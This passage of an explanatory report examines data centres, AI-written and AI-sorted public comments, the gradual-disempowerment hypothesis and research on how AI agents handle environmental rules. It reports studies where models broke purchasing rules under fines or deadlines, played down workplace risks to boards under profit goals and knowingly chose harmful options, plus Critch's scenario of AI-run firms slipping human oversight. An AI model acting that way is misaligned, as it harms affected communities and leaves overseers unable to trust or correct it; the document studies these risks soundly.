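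Confidentiality agreements can keep people from learning of a project in time to oppose it. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington asked Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres whether they had signed such agreements, and 25 of 31 had. Developers say that secrecy keeps landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning their plans. These are ordinary business reasons, and councils sign similar agreements with other employers. But residents may first hear of a project only weeks before the vote, when their officials may already have been negotiating for months. In Tucson, county officials signed a confidentiality agreement for the Project Blue data centre, and residents learned from journalists that Amazon was behind it.

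Data centres bring the tax revenue and jobs that supporters cite, but unevenly. They provide almost half of the property tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, but most came from construction, and a typical data centre employs about 50 people once it opens. A town that offers tax breaks to attract one may therefore get little in return.

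The argument about national competition is harder to judge locally. If American AI protects the country, the benefit is spread over 340 million people, while the noise and smoke affect a few thousand, so the neighbours might block a project worth building. The usual answer is to compensate them or reduce the harm. Filters on the turbines would have reduced the harm in Southaven without stopping the data centre, but of the 33 turbines there in April 2026, only the 14 smallest had proper controls for nitrogen oxides.

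### AI in public comments and environmental reviews

Government agencies have begun to use AI in the procedures through which people object to projects. PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing for the US Department of Energy, searches past environmental reviews and helps staff sort public comments on new ones. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations and had already used it on an aviation rule. The department's chief lawyer told staff that the rules needn't be perfect or even very good, only "good enough."

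People still approve these documents, and software that finds the relevant page among thousands could help residents as much as officials. But a summary could leave out an important comment. Suppose 2,000 people write about traffic and one retired engineer points out that the developer's map puts a well in the wrong place. Software that groups comments by theme could easily file that letter under "water concerns", and officials might never read it.

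AI can also write public comments to regulators. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in Southern California, voted seven to five against rules to reduce nitrogen oxides from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required manufacturers to sell a growing share of electric models and pay a fee on each gas model. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them.

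The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a public affairs consultant had organised these comments through CiviClick, a company that uses AI to help run lobbying campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it. Those three cases don't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Many may have come from people who agreed to send a letter that software had written for them, much as earlier campaigns used form letters.

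It is also unclear whether the comments defeated the rules. The gas industry, property owners and many local officials opposed the rules too, mostly because of the cost to households. But the rules would have passed if two board members had switched their votes, so even a small influence on the board could have mattered.

New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on internet regulation sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 were fake. Much of the fraud was easy to spot because thousands of messages used the same wording. AI can now word each letter differently at almost no cost, so an agency can no longer tell an organised campaign from thousands of separate complaints just by reading them.

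Officials may respond to fake signs of public concern as they do to real ones. Chinese regulators did so when researchers paid for likes on pollution complaints. If officials learn that such signals are easy to fake, they may ignore the real ones too. Agencies could ask commenters to prove who they are, but that would discourage some people who fear their employer or the company they are complaining about.

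The same technology can help people who can't afford a lawyer. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to search a planning application for grounds for objection and draft the letter. Planning lawyers worry that such tools will swamp councils with objections and cite cases that don't exist. But developers already pay consultants to write hundreds of pages in favour of their projects, and until recently few neighbours could respond in the same detail.

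## If AI-run institutions stop depending on the people affected

An AI-run institution is a firm, agency or state body in which AI systems make or effectively determine most decisions, regardless of who holds formal authority. Political voice protects people only if decision-makers need something from them or fear what they can do, and some AI researchers expect both the need and the fear to fade. Under their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, but it covers human influence in general and hardly mentions the environment. The argument depends on five premises when applied to air, water, forests and the climate.

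| Premise | Evidence or forecast? |
|---|---|
| Institutions protect commons partly because they need people's labour, taxes, votes and compliance | Good evidence for votes and public pressure, thin evidence for labour and taxes |
| Human decision-makers suffer some of the harm themselves | True, but their share is usually small |
| AI can reduce each of these kinds of dependence | Mostly a forecast |
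| Pollution that harms people may leave machines unharmed | True of many pollutants, but not all |
| Competition rewards those who ignore costs that nobody can charge them for | Good evidence for human firms and governments, a forecast for AI-run ones |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't automatically support the others.

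### What institutions need people for

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions can't function without them. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to labour and about 70 percent is consumer spending, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and obey most laws without being forced to, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

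AI could weaken all of these ties. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, run its offices with software, and rely on automated surveillance and weapons. Kulveit and colleagues think it would then have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or give in to protests. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or government may adopt AI just to keep up with its rivals.

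Companies that depend on workers can have a reason to limit pollution. In 2014 Panasonic promised extra pay to employees it sent to China, to compensate for the air pollution there. A company staffed by software would save that money and have less reason to want clean air.

The Soviet record suggests, however, that a state's need for people's labour protects them only weakly. The state needed its steelworkers but left them to live in badly polluted cities. People can work for decades in air that is slowly killing them. Soviet workers also had no free unions and needed official permission to move to many cities. An employer's need for workers probably protects them only if they can leave, strike or organise. If so, people in free countries have more to lose from automation than Soviet workers would have had.

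### Oil states as a partial test

A rentier state gets much of its income from selling a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate what might happen when governments no longer need people's money. The rulers can pay the army and the elite for their loyalty, and everyone else has less to bargain with. If the comparison holds for the environment, rentier states should protect it less well than other states of similar wealth.

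Nigeria seems to fit this pattern. For decades oil supplied most of the federal government's revenue, while people in the Niger Delta lived among oil spills and gas flares. In 1995 the military government executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had led protests by the Ogoni people. In 2011 the United Nations Environment Programme reported that families in one Ogoni community were drinking well water containing benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 900 times the guideline level. A 1979 law had ordered oil companies to stop routine flaring by 1984, but governments kept granting exemptions, and flaring continued even after elections returned in 1999.

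Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it has restricted flaring since the early 1970s and has taxed carbon dioxide from its offshore platforms since 1991. It had competitive elections, independent courts and a tax-paying public long before it found oil in 1969, and it kept all three. A government may therefore stay accountable when it gains a new source of income if people already have strong ways to influence it.

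Two countries can't settle the question, and adding more wouldn't help much because oil is a dirty industry. A rentier state may be polluted because it pumps oil, not because it can ignore its citizens. Qatar and Kuwait have some of the world's highest carbon dioxide emissions per person, but they also have cheap fuel, extreme heat and little fresh water, so they use a lot of energy to cool buildings and desalinate seawater. The comparison also tests only the premise about taxes. Oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, and their rulers are exposed to the air pollution too. An AI-run state could depend less on people than any oil state has.

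### Resources that people need and machines don't

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines an extreme version of this idea, in which companies buy software that first advises their managers and later replaces them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms, in industries such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs no people.

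The web of AI-run firms sells people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that it harms consumers. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing. In one version of the scenario, countries with strict rules also lose business to countries with loose ones. Eventually the firms use up or destroy things that people need to survive but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

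Kulveit and colleagues quote a later piece in which Critch puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50 percent, with pollution and resource depletion among the possible causes. This is a personal judgement, not a calculation from data. Oxygen is the least plausible of his three examples, since burning every known reserve of coal, oil and gas would use up only a few percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The other two, farmland and fresh water, are much easier to exhaust. Human planners let the Aral Sea lose most of its water in a few decades.

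Protecting computers might also protect people from some environmental harms. Data centres need cooling, steady electricity and dry ground, so their operators have some reason to want a stable climate. Sulphurous air also corrodes circuits. But lead in drinking water, nitrates in rivers and the loss of forests do not damage computers.

Operators can also protect the machines without protecting anyone else, by filtering the air inside the building and cooling the computers with treated sewage. In the model by Bernard, Hotte and Winer, rich people lose interest in clean air once they can buy protection for themselves, and an AI-run firm could be in a similar position. It would also have little reason to protect the climate because, like a single country, it would suffer only a small share of the damage from its own emissions.

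Another objection is that if AI managers did what shareholders wanted, they would presumably find water for shareholders who were running out of it. Critch's story therefore seems to require managers that don't really serve their owners. Critch replies that competition could produce such managers anyway. A board that often checks on its AI chief executive gets decisions it likes, but more slowly. Each board cuts back on checks to keep up with its rivals, although all of them would prefer that everyone kept checking.

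This is the same problem as with bluefin tuna, with oversight in place of fish. The account is coherent, but nobody has observed this happening on this scale. Governments could also require every firm to keep the checks, as they set emission limits for every factory, so that no firm would fall behind by obeying. Competition between countries is harder to address because they have no government above them.

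A simulation called GovSim gives some idea of how groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) manage a shared fishery, a shared pasture or an environment that their production pollutes. All but a small fraction of the AI models tested failed to sustain the resource, mostly because they didn't work out the long-term effects of taking too much, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026).

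A later version let five agents propose and vote on their own rules for the fishery. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that this raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when the fishery could not feed all five. Better models alone may not solve the problem, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites research in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to more cooperation. These are small games, though, and real fishing fleets also operate under enforced laws.

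### What is left of the approval rule

The rule for a single project shows which kind of dependence matters most. A decision-maker approves a project if bB > (e + ps + c)D. In the original example (benefit 100, damage 300), the left side was 5 and the right side 9.3, so the decision-maker refused. Now suppose that software makes the decision but voters can still punish the agency that runs it. The decision-maker's own exposure, e, drops to zero, and the right side becomes

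0.6 × 0.05 × 300 = 9

The agency still refuses. For an ordinary project, it hardly matters that software has no lungs.

Exposure matters much more when the damage is enormous. A human dictator who fears nobody (s = 0, c = 0) but suffers a thousandth of any damage would refuse a project with a benefit of 100 if the damage were greater than 5,000. The left side is again 5, and 0.001 × 5,000 = 5. Without exposure, no amount of damage would make the dictator refuse. Critch's scenario is therefore conceivable for machines in a way that it isn't for human rulers, who would also run out of water.

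If the people affected also cannot harm the institution, s is zero and the only remaining term is c, the penalty that someone above the institution has set for damage. At c = 0.02 the right side is 0.02 × 300 = 6, and the institution refuses the project. At c = 0.01 the right side is 3, and it approves. The term p no longer has any effect because the rule multiplies it by zero, so the decision would be the same even if everybody knew about the damage.

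Protection then depends on whoever sets the institution's objective. In an AI-run institution, b and c are simply the weights that this objective gives to benefit and damage. With e and s at zero, the institution approves a project whenever

B / D > c / b

With b = 0.05 and c = 0.02, it counts damage at two-fifths of its true size, so it approves a project with a benefit of 100 even if the damage is as high as 250.

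The people in control could choose better weights. If they set c equal to b, the institution would approve only projects that do more good than harm, and it would count harm to foreigners or people not yet born as fully as harm to anyone else. None of the human governments described so far has managed that. China's leaders have shown that an order from above can clean the air, and leaders have some reason to give such an order if they still breathe that air themselves.

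But an order from above leaves little margin for error if nothing else supports it. Suppose c is 0.02 and the institution's data miss a quarter of the damage, as Chinese cities' reports did before automatic monitoring. The effective penalty is then 0.015, the right side is 4.5, and the project goes ahead. In the earlier Chinese example, the same error did not change the decision because a little exposure and public pressure made up for it. An objective can also leave something out, as China's river targets left out mercury. And China's campaign followed public anger, but a government that no longer needed the public's cooperation might not worry about that anger.

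AI developers also help to set c. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidelines for Anthropic's model Claude that compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect other people. A few models may run thousands of firms, so one developer's choice could spread widely, for better or worse.

### How AI models treat environmental rules

Researchers have begun to test what models do when a client's interests conflict with other people's. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. They were told to watch costs and were given an environmental rule for purchases over $1,000. In its strictest wording, the rule required suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. The assistants had to choose a supplier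 of printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800 but wasn't certified, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver.

With the strict wording and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, seven models obeyed less often. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from obeying 100 percent of the time to 34 percent, and returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit likely. If the chance of an audit were one in ten, for example, the expected fine would be $240, while obeying would cost $2,400. The fine had led models to treat breaking the rule as something they could pay for. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for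 lateness.

This is a problem for the approval rule, which assumes that penalties add together. In these models, a small outside penalty (s) seems to have weakened the obedience they learned in training (c). A regulator whose fines are low might therefore get more compliance by not mentioning them.

Across all wordings and fines, the models chose certified suppliers between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. These averages make the models look less law-abiding than they were, because one of the three wordings allowed the company to use any supplier.

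Other results are more worrying. When the researchers reported the regulation in neutral wording and added a board policy that put cost first, five models chose a certified supplier no more than 4 percent of the time. When the fine was small and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model chose one more than 9 percent of the time. Under a deadline, an explicit instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user wanted, restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

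By contrast, news that another company had been fined raised compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8 to 92 percent. Human reviewers could have caught most of the violations, because the models mentioned the rule in 96 percent of them.

The experiment tests obedience to an environmental rule more than concern for the people affected. It doesn't describe anyone whom pollution would harm, and an ISO certificate shows that a supplier has a system for managing its environmental effects, not that it pollutes less.

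*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by putting each in charge of one of two competing companies. In one scenario, each company could make a household cleaner with a cheap formula that harmed the environment or a safe one that cost more. Other scenarios concerned privacy and honesty towards a business partner. Across all the scenarios, the models took the ethical option between 7.9 and 76.3 percent of the time. In versions of the same games without moral stakes, they cooperated between 0 and 34 percent of the time, and every model cooperated more when moral stakes were present. The models therefore gave some weight to harm, but the amount varied widely.

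A company's stated goals can also affect what its leaders find out. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight AI models documents containing ambiguous warnings, such as workplace accidents that had doubled twice in three quarters, each with a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials when the instructions stated no goal, and in 60.5 percent when they said that the main objective was to maximise profit. The models identified the risk in over 99 percent of trials either way, but were more likely to explain it away when given the profit goal.

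A goal of safety alone produced no such shift. Models given a goal that combined profit with safety dismissed risks 6.4 percentage points more often than models given no goal, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance. Profit alone produced an increase of 8.3 points in the same test. Adding the word "safety" to a company's objective may therefore achieve little. The documents concerned accidents at work and a chemical's warning label. If models treat reports of a leaking waste pond in the same way, a board could remain unaware of the leak without ever asking anyone to hide it, much as Soviet leaders remained ignorant of problems when ministries reported on themselves.

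Models can also break rules when nobody asks them to. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, none of them environmental. Every model refused when a user asked for a risky investment above the legal limit, but two of them broke the limit more than 90 percent of the time when they had a target for returns and nobody had asked them to break it. *ManagerBench* (2025) similarly found that models chose harmful options to meet their operational goals even though they recognised the harm.

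All of these tests are simulations, mostly using models smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, so they can't show how often such failures happen in real companies. But they do show that the choice of model and a few words in its instructions can change how much weight the environment gets. People living beside a factory normally wouldn't know which model the company uses or what its instructions say.

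### Votes, courts and AI advocates

Elections and courts would still exist if software ran firms and agencies. A judge can hold a company liable for unpermitted turbines whether a person or a program ordered them. Courts can also penalize a company that doesn't need its victims. In 2021 a Dutch appeal court found Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for spills that damaged farmland and fishponds in two villages in the Niger Delta. So s need not be zero when an institution stops needing people's labour, as long as someone else can penalize it.

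Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects people to keep these powers in name only. They would still vote, but officials would increasingly approve what AI systems recommended and lose the expertise to question it. A pollution agency that had let its engineers go could still reject a recommendation, but nobody there could explain what was wrong with it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not observations of any government.

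Courts also need to know whom to charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's web page and places a harmful order. The supplier, the model's developer and the company that let the agent buy things unsupervised all contributed to the harm. The agent may place forty such orders before anyone checks.

According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), legal scholars have suggested holding manufacturers liable even without proof of fault, or building "law-following" agents that refuse illegal orders from their owners. AI could also make responsibility easier to trace. In *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated company run by AI agents, the software stores every message and decision, along with the role that proposed each decision. Few human firms keep such complete records. Such records would help the victims of a spill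 only if a court could make the company hand them over.

AI could help affected people directly by making it cheaper to monitor polluters. Software could soon do the checking that students did by hand in the Chinese experiment with citizen complaints, and do it for every monitored plant. AI could also help neighbours organise. Congleton's objection to Coase was that bringing a polluter's victims together costs too much, but AI agents might negotiate for thousands of people at once. Those people would still need something to offer, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have less money as AI takes over their work. Cheaper monitoring raises p, which protects people only while s is above zero. Officials might even start to ignore the public if AI makes comments very easy to write.

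Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with AI-run institutions. For example, an AI advocate for a river's users could read every permit application and object within minutes. It would raise s if it could block a permit or take a case to court, but if it could only give advice, it would have the same weakness as the Welsh commissioner for future generations.

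The agent would also have to stay loyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that the other party in a negotiation can flatter an agent, pressure it or invent an emergency. In the toner experiment, mentioning a deadline led most models to drop an environmental rule, even when they were instructed to obey the law.

### What people have delegated so far

People today mostly leave small decisions to AI agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes products that dispute bills by phone, book restaurant tables and make sales calls. Algorithms have handled many share trades, product recommendations and delivery routes for years. Companies are now giving agents work in purchasing, finance and supply chains, according to Okamoto and colleagues. AI decisions may first affect the environment through this work, because a purchasing agent that ignores a rule on suppliers can do so thousands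 of times.

People still make the decisions that matter most for pollution, such as whether to license a mine or build a power station. Human board members approved xAI's turbines, and human voters rejected data centres. Human-run companies also leave others to bear many of their costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI firms don't bear the full environmental costs of their operations.

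People can also delegate a decision without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people keep meaningful influence if they can overrule a system, replace it or change the arrangement, and that disempowerment is permanent only when they have no realistic way to regain influence. An agency that lets software draft permits is not permanently disempowered if it can still reject them and still employs people who understand them.

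Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far the process has gone by tracking, for example, labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the role of AI in drafting policy. For the environment, it would also be useful to track how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation on a permit, and whether people living near the site can still get officials to overrule one.
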